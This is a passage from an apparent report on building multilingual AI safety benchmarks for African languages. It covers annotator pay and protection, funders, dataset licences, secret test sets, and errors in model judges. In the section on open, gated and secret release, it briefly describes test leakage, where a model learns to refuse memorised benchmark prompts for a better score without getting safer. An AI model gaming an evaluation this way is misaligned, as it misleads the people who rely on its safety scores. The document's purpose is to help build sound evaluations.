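The table also leaves out taxes, agency fees and the cost of bringing people together. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a Kenyan speech dataset, reports the last of these in unusual detail. At the rates its team paid, a venue and refreshments for ten participants would cost 5,000 to 7,000 shillings a day, or about $40 to $55. Field staff also received money for phone credit, meals, transport and accommodation. Coordinators for some languages earned 700 shillings for each speaker they recruited who completed an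 hour of usable recordings.

### Which wage is fair?

Most teams that explain their rates compare them with local wages. A team that pays only somewhat above the local rate can afford more prompts, and it avoids paying a student annotator more than the lecturer who supervises her, which is a reasonable concern for a university that will keep working with both. But local rates reproduce the inequality between countries. *GENDIS* paid its Kenyan annotators two to three times as much as its Indian ones for the same kind of work.

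A second standard is the living wage, which is enough to cover a worker's food, rent, transport and schooling in a particular place. The argument for it is that a wage can be legal and normal for the area but still too low to live on, especially where many people are looking for work. A living wage suits permanent staff better than annotators, because no one can live on 12 hours of labeling comments at an ordinary hourly rate. A fair rate for short jobs should therefore include something for the unpaid time between them.

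The third standard is equal pay for equal work across countries. Labels are equally useful wherever the annotator lives, and reading a death threat is no easier where wages are lower. *SEA-SafeguardBench* paid a flat rate, but this may not be an example of equal pay across countries, because its annotators were all students at a top university in the region and may have been hired in a single labour market.

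One objection to equal pay is that a dollar buys more in some countries than in others. Another is that very high pay can weaken consent, because someone earning several times the usual wage may find it hard to stop when the work becomes distressing. I'd put less weight on the second objection if it leads to lower pay, since poor pay doesn't make anyone freer to leave.

Equal pay is also cheap for a small project. If all nine *GENDIS* annotators had worked 12 hours at the top Kenyan rate, the wage bill would have been about $188 instead of $106 to $121. A sensible rule for a project in several countries is to pay everyone doing the same task at least the highest of those countries' living wages. If the budget can't cover this, it is usually better to use fewer prompts than to lower pay.

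### Protecting people from the material

In the budget above, each of the three labellers spends about 33 hours on the prompts, many of them abusive. In 2024, *RTP-LX* asked its translators and annotators to take breaks and put their own well-being first. Some benchmark papers from 2025 and 2026 describe more concrete protections. AfriGuard's annotators, for example, signed consent forms after learning that they might see hate speech, sexual content and material on self-harm. They also had safety training, extra time, optional breaks and someone to contact for support. These are small research projects, and firms that label data for developers may work quite differently.

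The most thorough preparation was for a dataset of online abuse against women, in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a content moderation researcher taught the annotators to recognise signs of trauma and to work in ways that reduce the harm. All the annotators finished this training before they started labelling.

The *ALTO* team also reduced how much people had to read. It collected about 19,000 posts and messages, then used active learning, in which a model selects the items whose labels would improve it most, so annotators labelled only 3,022. This saves money and spares annotators some distress, but the selected items may be harder to judge than average, and about 42% of those used in the experiments were abusive. All the annotators were women, because people targeted by abuse often judge it differently from others.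 This improves the labels, but it gives the most distressing work to the people it is most likely to hurt. A team that recruits this way should plan for shorter sessions and more support.

Letting annotators skip items is simple and probably more useful than a support line. *AfrIFact*'s annotators could skip documents without penalty, and the 32 annotators for *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, could opt out if the material made them uncomfortable. But this right means little if workers lose money by skipping, so a team that pays by the item should pay for skipped items too. Breaks should also be paid. A ten-minute paid break in every hour would raise the 100 hours of labelling to 120 paid hours and add $200 to $930 to the budget.

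*PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and model judgements in Indian languages, went further and kept people out of its safety test, citing "ethical concerns". A language model scored the answers to *RTP-LX*'s Hindi prompts instead. This protects annotators but moves some of the risk to users, because models miss some harmful content. In *RTP-LX*'s own results, models recognised violence and sexual content fairly well but often missed microaggressions and bias. Having a few trained people read a small sample, with the right to stop, would be a better compromise.

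It is hard to tell which protections work. *RTP-LX*'s exit survey had an 88% response rate and asked annotators about their politics, religion and interest in sport, but the published results don't cover how the work affected them. Adding a question about this, and asking it again a month later, would have taken little effort and been very useful.

### Who pays, and what that may change

Several of the African projects depend on the same few funders. The Lacuna Fund paid for *AfriHate* and supported AfriGuard and *AfrIFact*. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supported the latter two directly. The fund's backers in 2021 were Google.org, the Rockefeller Foundation, and Canadian and German development bodies, according to TechAwkNG's *Lacuna Fund projects supporting NLP technologies across Africa set to receive funding* (2021). The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025)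 records a grant of nearly $5 million over 40 months for language models and tools.

The newest large source of funding is LINGUA Africa, which the Masakhane African Languages Hub runs with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Grants range from $50,000 to $250,000, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). At the costs in the budget above, the largest grant would pay for a benchmark in ten languages. Projects can also get up to $400,000 in computing credits, usable only on Microsoft's and Google's cloud services.

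There is little sign that developers' money softened these benchmarks' results, which is the most obvious way it could affect them. Google.org supported AfriGuard, but Azime and colleagues still reported that Google's ShieldGemma filter did poorly in African languages, with an average F1 score of 53.1% for its better version. Three of *TukaBench*'s six authors work at Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did well on the test, even though the team's filtering of the prompts had worked against it.

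Funders probably have more influence over which projects exist. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants* reports more than 800 applications and lists benchmarks among what applicants could build. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* names the 26 winners, and none of the project titles mentions safety testing. Most concern health, farming, education or speech technology, which match the priorities listed in ICTworks' *Apply Now $250,000 for African Language AI Projects*. These are good causes, and perhaps few applicants proposed a safety benchmark. But Microsoft and Google.org helped select the winners, and both are tied to companies whose models such a benchmark would test.

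A team that hopes for a second grant may also avoid embarrassing the funder without being asked, and readers can't detect this influence from the paper. The usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own doesn't help much. Before taking the money, a team should get a written agreement that it can publish. Its paper should state whether any funder saw the results early or had a say in which models the team tested. Some teams can also seek other sources of funding. Sweden's aid agency, the United Nations Population Fund and the Christchurch Call Foundation funded *ALTO*, for example.

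## Settling ownership and access: licences, community control and secret test sets

The terms of a grant may determine who can use a benchmark before anyone writes a prompt. Funders of African datasets typically require release under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up all rights in a work, according to *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), written for the European think tank Open Future. Some African researchers and lawyers now think this is the wrong default and have written their own licences. These are mainly for training data, though, and a benchmark needs different terms of use.

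### What a builder can own

A licence is a permission, so it matters only where the user would otherwise be breaking the law. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, list the kinds of law that can give a dataset's owner something to license, including copyright, data protection, contracts and confidentiality. The parts of a benchmark differ a good deal in how well these protect them:

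| Part | What may protect it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that people wrote | Copyright | A one-line question may be too short to qualify |
| Prompts that a model wrote | In some countries, nothing | Human corrections may qualify, but only the corrections |
| The collection as a whole | Copyright in the selection; a special database right in the EU | The EU right is for makers based in the EU |
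| Voice recordings | Rights in the recording, plus privacy and data protection law | Copies are hard to trace |
| Harm categories and ideas for scams | Almost nothing | Anyone can write their own version |
| Unpublished items | Confidentiality agreements | Protection is weak once the items leak |

Copyright mainly covers copying, adapting and publishing. Typing a prompt into a model and reading the answer is more like reading a book than reprinting it. The computer does make a temporary copy, and countries treat such copies differently, but a benchmark's builder can't rely on copyright to stop a company from testing its model or publishing the score. To control that, the builder needs a contract that users accept before they get the file. The contract binds only those who accept it, not someone who finds a copy elsewhere.

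The builder also needs permission from everyone who contributed. In many countries, a freelance translator owns the copyright in her translation unless she has signed it over. A simple way to settle this at the start is the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, a form in which contributors record what each of them did and what share each has. *Terms of Care* (2026) has a five-step worksheet for disability communities that want to draft their own dataset licence, with tick boxes for what users may do. A team could work through something similar with its prompt writers in an afternoon.

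A team that reuses other people's text has to follow the terms attached to it. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) audited more than twenty families of African text and speech collections and found that builders rarely apply the rules on combining licences. A team can't publish one dataset that mixes material under CC BY-SA, which makes users share adaptations on the same terms, with material under CC BY-NC, which bars commercial use. A "no derivatives" clause even rules out adding labels. The audit also covers JW300, a popular collection that the online library OPUS removed after lawyers confirmed that it broke the source website's terms. A benchmark built from forum or social media posts could run into the same problem.

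### Data sovereignty

Data sovereignty is a community's authority over how others collect, use and share data from or about it. The best-known statement of the idea is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE was a response to the FAIR principles, which say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but don't cover who gains from the reuse.

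For a Swahili safety benchmark, collective benefit would mean that speakers benefit from the testing, for example by getting a safer chatbot. Authority to control would mean that a group of speakers can approve or refuse users of the benchmark. Responsibility would require users to show that group how they used the items, and ethics would require the builders to consider who might get hurt, including by future uses.

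Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, put similar ideas into a licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and the Kaitiakitanga licence treats whoever holds the data as its guardian, with benefits going back to the people it came from. Tarkowski quotes Te Hiku Media as saying that by simply open-sourcing their data they would "further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". A guardian can refuse a request for the data, a power that an owner permanently gives up by choosing CC0.

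It is less clear who the guardian of Swahili would be. The CARE principles were written for Indigenous peoples, some of which have recognised institutions that can speak for them. Swahili has many millions of speakers in several countries and no such institution. In practice a university or a network like Masakhane would fill the role, and contributors would have to trust it.

### The NOODL licence, clause by clause

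The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, is the most developed African attempt to write these ideas into a standard licence. Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University in Nairobi led the work, and they launched it at the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar in September 2024. It starts from the familiar Creative Commons terms and adds different conditions for users in richer countries. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by the Strathmore law centre that helped to develop it, goes through the main clauses:

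- **Who counts as local.** The standard recipient is a citizen and resident of a developing country. Tarkowski explains that this means any country the World Bank doesn't class as high-income.
- **What local users get.** They can use, change and share the data without paying, and the provider can't withdraw the permission as long as they keep to the terms.
- **What local users owe.** They must credit the creators and release any adapted version under the same or a compatible licence. They have to check where a recipient is before sending data outside the developing world.
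- **What everyone else owes.** Users in high-income countries must also pay royalties or provide some other benefit, and they must do so before they use the data.
- **What the provider promises.** Nothing about quality. The data comes "as is".
- **What happens after a breach.** The permission ends automatically, but it comes back if the user fixes the problem within 30 days. If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to adjust.

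The benefit can be money, but Okorie and Omino also suggest access to computers or a joint project in which the people who made the dataset help to build the product. The licence lets the provider choose, so a community has to decide what it wants and someone has to handle the correspondence.

The location test makes some cases hard to classify. A Kenyan doctoral student in Berlin is a citizen but not a resident, and an American who has lived in Nairobi for 20 years is the reverse. CIPIT says the term "recipient" can also cover people outside the main definition, but that doesn't settle either case. A multinational company with an office in Accra is even harder to classify. The largest gap is that China's AI companies owed nothing extra under the income test when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026. If the World Bank moves China into the high-income group, the five-year grace period would presumably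 apply to them.

Sources also disagree about whether the licence lets a Kenyan startup sell a product in Kenya. Okorie and Omino write that local users may use the data commercially only outside Africa and the developing world, and CIPIT's summary agrees. This would be an odd result for a licence meant to help local companies. Tarkowski reads the legal text as containing no general restriction on commercial use. *Mafoko* (Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues, 2025), which applies the licence to a collection of South African terminology, describes a third version, in which outsiders have to negotiate terms for commercial use. Since the licence's authors and users describe it so differently, a builder should have a lawyer read the text and should publish a plain statement of what it allows for that dataset.

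### How far NOODL has spread

At least three datasets use NOODL, though Tarkowski's assessment describes it as "a single license applied to a single dataset". The dataset Tarkowski counts is *DhoNam* (2025), from the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, which contains about 51 hours of speech from 59 speakers of Dholuo, a Kenyan language. Marivate and colleagues had already released Mafoko, with about 25,000 entries, under NOODL in 2025, and in May 2026 Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues added 3,565 labelled tweets in Setswana with *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. But the licence has barely spread beyond its makers. Mafoko and the Setswana tweets both come from the Pretoria research group that helped to create it, and the law centre behind it supported DhoNam.

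Tarkowski likes that NOODL makes sharing slower. If a company has to get in touch before using a dataset, it has to notice the people who made it, which it wouldn't have to do if it could simply download the data. At Maseno University, Dholuo contributors went to workshops on licensing and chose NOODL themselves. The university explains that CC0 may not suit communities that have been exploited, because it gives them no credit or control and doesn't let them set terms.

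He lists about as many weaknesses as merits. The licence gives little detail on how benefit-sharing works, and it does not require providers to consult the community about what to ask for. Somebody has to run the scheme for years, and it is unclear what a community could do if a company ignored the terms. Mozilla, which had backed the licence, paid for the assessment, so these criticisms are more telling than the praise. Okorie and Omino themselves concede that enforcement is a problem, because once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone take them to court. They suggest that governments set a standard for all AI developers.

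DhoNam's dataset page departs from NOODL's terms. NOODL requires users in rich countries to provide a benefit before they start using the data, but the page says only that they "are encouraged to establish partnerships". The page also forbids all users to re-share the data, although NOODL lets local users do so. A company that dislikes the terms can instead use Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, which offers 120 hours of Dholuo recordings (only 30 of them validated) under CC0 on the same platform. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces an openly licensed speech collection that also includes Dholuo. The African partners keep ownership of the WAXAL recordings they collected, but they have little control over them because anyone can use them under the open licence.

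### Esethu: putting fees back into the data

Lelapa AI, a South African company, wanted to separate Africa from everywhere else, rather than developing countries from developed ones as NOODL does, because companies in India or Brazil can also have far more resources than African ones. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's alternative, which has two parts.

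The first is an ordinary Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA, for research and other non-commercial use anywhere. The second is a separate agreement for commercial users, who pay a fee unless they are African. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country. One that operates abroad also qualifies if its largest shareholding is African. This test is clearer than NOODL's and closes the gap for Chinese companies.

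The commercial agreement requires all proceeds to go into making more data in isiXhosa or, if the parties agree, in another African language. This requirement is Esethu's main attraction, because a royalty paid to "the community" could easily be absorbed into one organisation's budget. However, it also prevents the community from spending the money on other things, such as schoolbooks.

The first dataset under the licence has ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight people reading a government magazine aloud. Training on it reduced a speech recogniser's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, measured on 40 minutes of speech from two of the eight. The data is useful, but it is unclear whether it can pay for its own growth. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand it to 893 hours within a year, with 700 speakers and four full-time transcribers.

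Their stated assumptions don't lead to that figure. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20% a quarter. Revenue over a year would then be 3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73)%, or about 16% of the original cost. At the original cost per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours of speech.

Nobody seems to have reported any fee income from Esethu or NOODL, or a case in which a dataset's owners enforced the terms. If there are buyers, collecting fees may get easier, because the Mozilla Foundation has announced a payment system for its data platform that lets uploaders set the price and keep the whole licence fee.

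Some communities may have wanted a licence like these more for reassurance than for income. Without a restrictive licence, some datasets would realistically never be released. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that collected over 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but never released them because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who made them.

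### The case for a plain open licence

An open licence such as CC BY, which requires only credit, is still the obvious choice for many builders. Anyone can use, correct or translate the benchmark from the day it appears, without filling in a form or consulting a lawyer, and this helps it get seen and cited. Faruna put the dataset for *LSR*, the small West African test, online and packaged it for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, so developers who already use Inspect could run it with very little work.

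Custom licence terms also cause confusion. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026), which covers five translation datasets, adds its own rules to CC BY-NC-SA, including bans on military use and on removing cultural or dialectal references. Both bans are understandable, but a user who sees only the Creative Commons label could break them without knowing.

Okorie and Omino reply that equal terms favour whoever has the most resources. They tell a story, based on their conversations with African researchers, in which four colleagues and their collaborators build a dataset in 20 languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, which gives everyone the same right to use it. A global technology company, the only user with the computers and engineers to do much with the data, soon turns it into a translation tool that local schools can't afford.

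To support this, they cite a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court on blind readers, who were harmed by needing copyright holders' permission for accessible books. The court said the law couldn't treat people in different situations as if they were alike. That's a good argument against assuming identical rules are fair, but the court lifted a restriction for the people it hurt most, while NOODL adds one for the users who are best off. This helps poorer users only if the richer ones pay or if the delay gives local companies time to catch up.

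### Why a test is different

Companies want training data, so a community can ask for something in return, but it has less leverage with a safety benchmark because it is mostly the community that wants the benchmark used. A developer that finds the terms of a Hausa benchmark inconvenient can skip it and release its model anyway. If it is the only one in Hausa, the developer then knows less about how its model behaves in the language, and Hausa speakers bear most of the risk.

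Suppose a team released a Swahili safety benchmark under NOODL. By CIPIT's account of the licence, these users would face the following terms:

| User | Before running the test |
|---|---|
| A student in Ghana | Nothing to pay |
| A developer in China | Nothing to pay (under the income test as of April 2026) |
| A developer in the United States | Must agree and provide a benefit |
| A university group in Switzerland | Must agree and provide a benefit |

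The Swiss group might discover that the American developer's model writes scam messages in Swahili, yet it would face the same obstacle as the developer. Esethu's research terms would give the Swiss group access. A company testing its own product is probably making commercial use of the data, although Okorie and Omino note that it is unclear what "non-commercial" covers, so a cautious legal department would refuse permission. Mafoko comes closest to a precedent, because Marivate and colleagues offer their terminology for testing translation systems as well as for building them, but a company has no reason to avoid being tested against a list of correct terms.

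The complaint about free riding is still partly justified. If speakers spend $15,000 checking a rich company's product, the company gets cheap quality control and perhaps a good score to advertise. It seems fair for developers to help pay, but making payment a condition of running the test is a poor way to collect the money. Yearly contributions to a common fund would be better, as long as they don't depend on the scores and contributors can't choose the test items.

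NOODL's broad idea of a benefit suggests that builders could ask developers for information instead of money. Each developer would send them its results in every language and, six months later, a note on what it had changed. This would take a company little effort, and speakers might value it more than a royalty. The builders would have to require it in a contract that comes with the file, because copyright in the prompts doesn't give anyone a right to see the scores.

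### Open, gated or secret

The choice of licence is connected to a second problem, test leakage. Developers train models on text from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's prompts and expected responses, a model may learn to refuse those particular requests without getting any safer on new ones. This can happen by accident or because somebody wants a better score, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

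Builders have three main ways to release a benchmark. They can put everything online, let people apply to download it, or keep the items secret and have a trusted host run the test.

| | Open release | Gated access | Secret set with a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Anyone can read the items and repeat the test | Approved users can | Only the host and its auditors can |
| Leakage | Likely in time | Slower, until somebody reposts the file | Lowest, though testing itself can expose items |
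| Community control | Little after release | Some, through approvals | Strong if speakers run the host, otherwise weak |
| Ease for developers | Download and run | A form and a wait | Must arrange the test with the host |

Open release is best for scrutiny, which matters a lot in this field. Outsiders can see that some of the Kazakh prompts deserved an answer, not a refusal, because the researchers printed them. To limit leakage, a builder can add a canary, a unique string of characters that developers can search for to remove the file from their training data. This works only if developers look for it, and someone who copies a few prompts into a blog post will probably leave the canary out.

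Gating is easy to set up, but a gate meant to keep people out also needs terms that forbid sharing. The Kenyan speech dataset *AfriVoices-KE* has a form that tracks who uses it, but its CC BY licence lets anyone who fills in the form post the recordings elsewhere. Gating makes most sense for material that could do damage in itself. A prompt asking for a scam message is fairly harmless, but the GSMA and Zindi contest also asked entrants for the model's answer, which might be a scam message that works. A team could publish prompts like these and gate the answers.

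Keeping the test set secret is the best protection against leakage. MLCommons hides the official prompts of its AILuminate safety benchmark and publishes separate ones for practice. But secrecy weakens over time, because testing a commercial chatbot over the internet means sending the prompts to the company's servers. The host therefore needs a written promise that the company won't keep the prompts or train on them. The people who wrote the items also know them, and 30 students won't all keep to a confidentiality agreement forever.

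Secrecy also hides mistakes. If a secret Hausa test set labels every use of *aboki* as an insult, developers will lose points for sensible answers and won't be able to find out why. The host should let a few speakers of the language from outside the project read the whole set in confidence, and publish old items when it replaces them, perhaps a third of the set each year. Developers also need a way to challenge a score.

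Community control of a secret test set depends almost entirely on who hosts it. A set held at a university in Kano, with Hausa speakers on the board that approves each test, would give speakers more authority than any of the licences above, because nobody could run the test without asking. If a foreign company hosted the same set, speakers would have less control than under CC BY, because they couldn't read their own benchmark. *AfriVoices-KE*, which holds back 5% of its data as a hidden test and releases the rest, is a useful model for a project that can't afford a full hosting service.

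### AfriGuard as a worked case

Azime and colleagues built AfriGuard for both training and testing models. Judging by the counts for each language, about half of its roughly 2,000 prompts are for training and half for testing. Having both in one public release is convenient because a developer who finds a weakness in Twi can use the training prompts to work on it and the test prompts to check whether that helped.

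Because both halves are public, the test prompts can end up in training data alongside the others. Even if they don't, training on the other half would make the test easier, because Grok generated both halves from the same instructions. A model could get better at recognising the kind of harmful Twi requests Grok generates and remain just as easy to fool with a request from someone in Kumasi.

A small secret test set would reveal this. Suppose the team paid Twi speakers who had never seen AfriGuard to write 200 new prompts, then gave the prompts to a host. If a developer's harmful-answer rate then fell from 20% to 4% on the public test but only from 20% to 15% on the secret one, most of the improvement would be specific to AfriGuard's style. Writing the new set would cost about $950 to $2,700 per language, at 15 minutes a prompt and the *RTP-LX* translation rates.

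AfriGuard's licence needs checking before anyone builds on the data. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, lists AfriGuard on a profile page for Israel Abebe Azime, but that page shows no licence for it. The dataset's own page is the place to check, though a licence stated there may not be reliable. Van Gassen found that WAXAL's dataset card contradicts its stated CC BY licence. If a dataset has no licence, the ability to download it doesn't include permission to republish or adapt it. Because of Grok's role, the team's rights may be strongest in the native speakers' corrections. AI companies' terms also often bar customers from using a model's output to build a competing model, which could matter to a developer who wants to train on AfriGuard.

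The two halves would also suit different licences. The training half is what NOODL and Esethu were written for, since a company can use it to improve a product it sells. Asking a rich company to pay for that half, or to fund more prompts in Wolof, wouldn't stop anyone from testing a model. A team could release the public test under CC BY, with a canary, and leave the secret prompts with the host. The team would have to settle this before collecting anything, because contributors need to know which half their work is for and nobody can take back a CC BY licence from people who already have the data.

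Someone also has to look after the files. Van Gassen found that 402 of the 405 web addresses behind a collection of Congolese radio recordings no longer work. A dataset kept on one researcher's personal account may go unmaintained if that person gets busy or changes jobs, so the team should give an institution a second copy and name the person who will answer requests after the grant ends.

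## Checking what the scores mean

A low harmful-answer rate in Amharic may mean that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests, but it may also mean that the model can barely read Amharic or that the judge scoring its answers can't read it. Someone choosing or regulating a chatbot often sees only the score, so the first things to check are the errors that make a bad result look good.

### Deflections can pass for safety

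*TukaBench* sorts answers to harmful prompts into three groups: harmful answers, refusals and deflections. A benchmark that only measures whether an answer was harmful counts every deflection as a success. On the locally written prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers 23.6% of the time in English and 17.8% in Amharic, so by that measure it was safer in Amharic. But it refused 67.9% of the English prompts and only 38.5% of the Amharic ones. It deflected the rest, 8.5% in English and 43.7% in Amharic.

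The combined figure is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o failed to show that it would refuse. It doesn't measure danger, since a confused answer usually does little damage. Another option is to leave out the deflections and count only harmful answers and refusals. Of these, 26% were harmful in English and 32% in Amharic, which reverses the original ranking. But the prompts that GPT-4o understood may not be typical of the rest.

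Deflections also tend to become less common as models improve, and harmful answers replace some of them. On the same Amharic prompts, xAI's Grok-3 deflected 50.2% of the time and the newer Grok-4.3 only 27.4%, while the harmful-answer rate rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Refusals rose by more than 17 percentage points, so most of the change was for the better. Still, anyone who had approved Grok-3 for Amharic because of its 13.1% harmful-answer rate would have been relying partly on the model's poor Amharic.

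Native speakers later labelled a sample of answers from five models, and their labels show how badly a single rate can mislead:

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| Nyanja | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% |

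Amharic has the lowest harmful-answer rate and the lowest refusal rate of the six languages. Swahili has a higher harmful-answer rate than Amharic, but it is the only language in which the models refused most of the prompts.

A model can deflect a prompt that it understands. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, and it surely understood them. Perhaps it changed the subject or answered a harmless version of the question, which can be a good response. Harmless prompts help show which deflections come from confusion, because a model has little other reason to deflect them. GPT-4o deflected 13% of the harmless prompts in English and 39% in Amharic, so much of its trouble with Amharic is probably a failure to understand.

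Azime and colleagues found the same problem with AfriGuard. They use the term "incidental non-assistance" for answers that avoid doing harm only because they are incoherent, incomplete, irrelevant or in the wrong language. Their model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gives these answers no credit for safety. It also scores language quality separately, from 0 to 100. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 for language quality in English and 8.4 in the African languages, and its safety score fell from 76.0 to 32.2. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 for language quality and 96.7 for safety in the African languages, but it belongs to the same model family as the judge, so a second judge from another company would be a useful check.

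GPT-OSS-20B scored only 6.4 for language quality in the African languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same model in 60 languages, it gave harmful answers to just 0.4% of the translated prompts. The two tests cover different sets of languages, so the 0.4% may be sound for many of the 60. But some of those safe answers are worth reading to see whether anyone could have used them.

### How far to trust a model judge

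*TukaBench* used GPT-4.1 as its judge and checked it against human labels. It collected five models' answers to 50 harmful prompts in six African languages, 1,500 answers in all. Three native speakers of each language independently labelled every answer as harmful, refused or deflected, and the majority label became the reference.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the speakers on 79.8% of the Swahili answers but only 57.0% of the Amharic ones. These figures are slightly inflated because the team left out answers on which all three speakers disagreed. Judging by the published percentages, this excluded about one in eight Amharic answers. Newer judges did a little better overall, but Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 reached only 62.6% and 60.1% in Amharic.

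An agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge labels too many answers as harmful or too few. Here the judge, GPT-4.1, probably missed many harmful answers. The speakers labelled 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers as harmful, while GPT-4.1 labelled 12.7% as harmful on the locally written prompts in African languages, the set on which GPT-5.2 did worst. The speakers saw only a sample of prompts, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suspect that the published rates are too low.

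The way reviewers check labels can also affect how often they agree with the judge. AfriGuard's reviewers saw the judge's labels and said whether they agreed. They accepted 92 to 96% of the labels in Amharic and Swahili, and 87 to 90% in Yoruba. These rates are much higher than *TukaBench*'s, no doubt partly because the judge was newer and the task was different. But it is also easier to agree with a label than to choose one. Reviewers should label the answers before they see the judge's labels.

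Some judges refuse to judge some harmful prompts. In tests by Azime and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to return a judgement for 5.2% of the harmful prompts in English and 36.3% in African languages. Claude Fable 5 failed on 62.9% in English and 70.8% in African languages. The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it almost never failed. With Gemini as the judge, a script that skipped missing judgements without reporting them would compare a nearly complete English test with an African-language test missing more than a third of its harmful prompts, possibly the worst ones.

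If a builder knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. Applied to harmful answers, it is:

true rate = (R + C − 1) / (H + C − 1)

R is the share of answers that the judge labels harmful. H is the share of truly harmful answers that it catches, and C is the share of all other answers that it correctly clears. Here is an invented model that is equally unsafe in two languages, with a judge that reads one of them better:

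| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly harmful | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 180 (H = 0.90) | 120 (H = 0.60) |
| Other answers it flags by mistake | 40 (C = 0.95) | 40 (C = 0.95) |
| Rate the judge reports | 22% | 16% |

The model seems safer in Swahili only because the judge misses more unsafe responses in that language. For Swahili, the formula gives (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.55 = 20%, the same as for English.

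The builder has to estimate H and C from answers that people have labelled. Suppose speakers label 500 of the Swahili answers, as in the earlier budget, and find that 100 are harmful. The judge caught 60 of those and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 400. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 27% for the true rate. An interval for the raw score would be narrower, at 14% to 18%, but wouldn't include the true rate.

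If the 500 answers are a random sample of this model's answers, the speakers' labels alone put the rate at 20%, with an interval of 17 to 24%. That is a better estimate than the corrected score, and even an unlimited number of judged answers wouldn't make the corrected score as good, because the estimates of H and C are too rough. With a judge this weak, a team should report what the speakers found. The correction helps when the judge is good or human labels are scarce, and Lee and colleagues work out when it is better than using the human labels alone.

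*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why it is risky to save money by measuring the judge's errors on one model and using the same H and C for all the others. Suppose a second model gives harmful answers only 15% of the time in Swahili, but writes so clearly that the judge catches 90% of them. The judge will flag 17.75% of its answers, compared with 16% for the first model, so the safer model looks slightly worse. Correcting both scores with the first model's error rates gives 23% for the second model and 20% for the first, which makes the safer model look even worse by comparison.

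Fiedler found a real reversal of this kind when comparing two models on English exam questions, where the corrected estimate favored the worse model with high confidence. The same could easily happen in African languages. GPT-4.1's judgments matched those of Igbo speakers on 44.9% of GPT-4o's answers but on 72.3% of GPT-5.2's. Builders should therefore check the judge separately for every model as well as every language. Fiedler also recommends reporting H + C − 1 for each model, with its uncertainty. This value is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one, and 0.55 in the Swahili example.

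### Filters that thin out the weakest languages

Abdullahi and colleagues translated UbuntuGuard's items with Google Translate, then used a GPT-based program to score each translation's quality so they could remove bad ones. They compared these scores with their four volunteers' judgements of 20 items each and concluded that translations scoring above 70% reliably kept their meaning. They applied that cut-off to every language, keeping an item only if both its rules and its conversation scored above 70%.

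| Language | Test items before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 435 | 435 | 100% |
| Ewe | 345 | 345 | 100% |
| Akan | 313 | 313 | 100% |
| Zulu | 344 | 318 | 92% |
| Xhosa | 391 | 263 | 67% |
| Hausa | 468 | 278 | 59% |
| Yoruba | 317 | 144 | 45% |
| Ganda | 166 | 74 | 45% |
| Nyanja | 144 | 39 | 27% |
| Igbo | 388 | 98 | 25% |
| Tumbuka | 261 | 0 | 0% |

Removing garbled items is better than scoring models on them, but the filter keeps only the items Google translated well, which are probably simpler and contain fewer local terms. The Igbo score therefore covers only the quarter of the items that were easiest to translate, while the Swahili score covers all of them. If models do worse on the missing items, UbuntuGuard overstates how well they handle Igbo.

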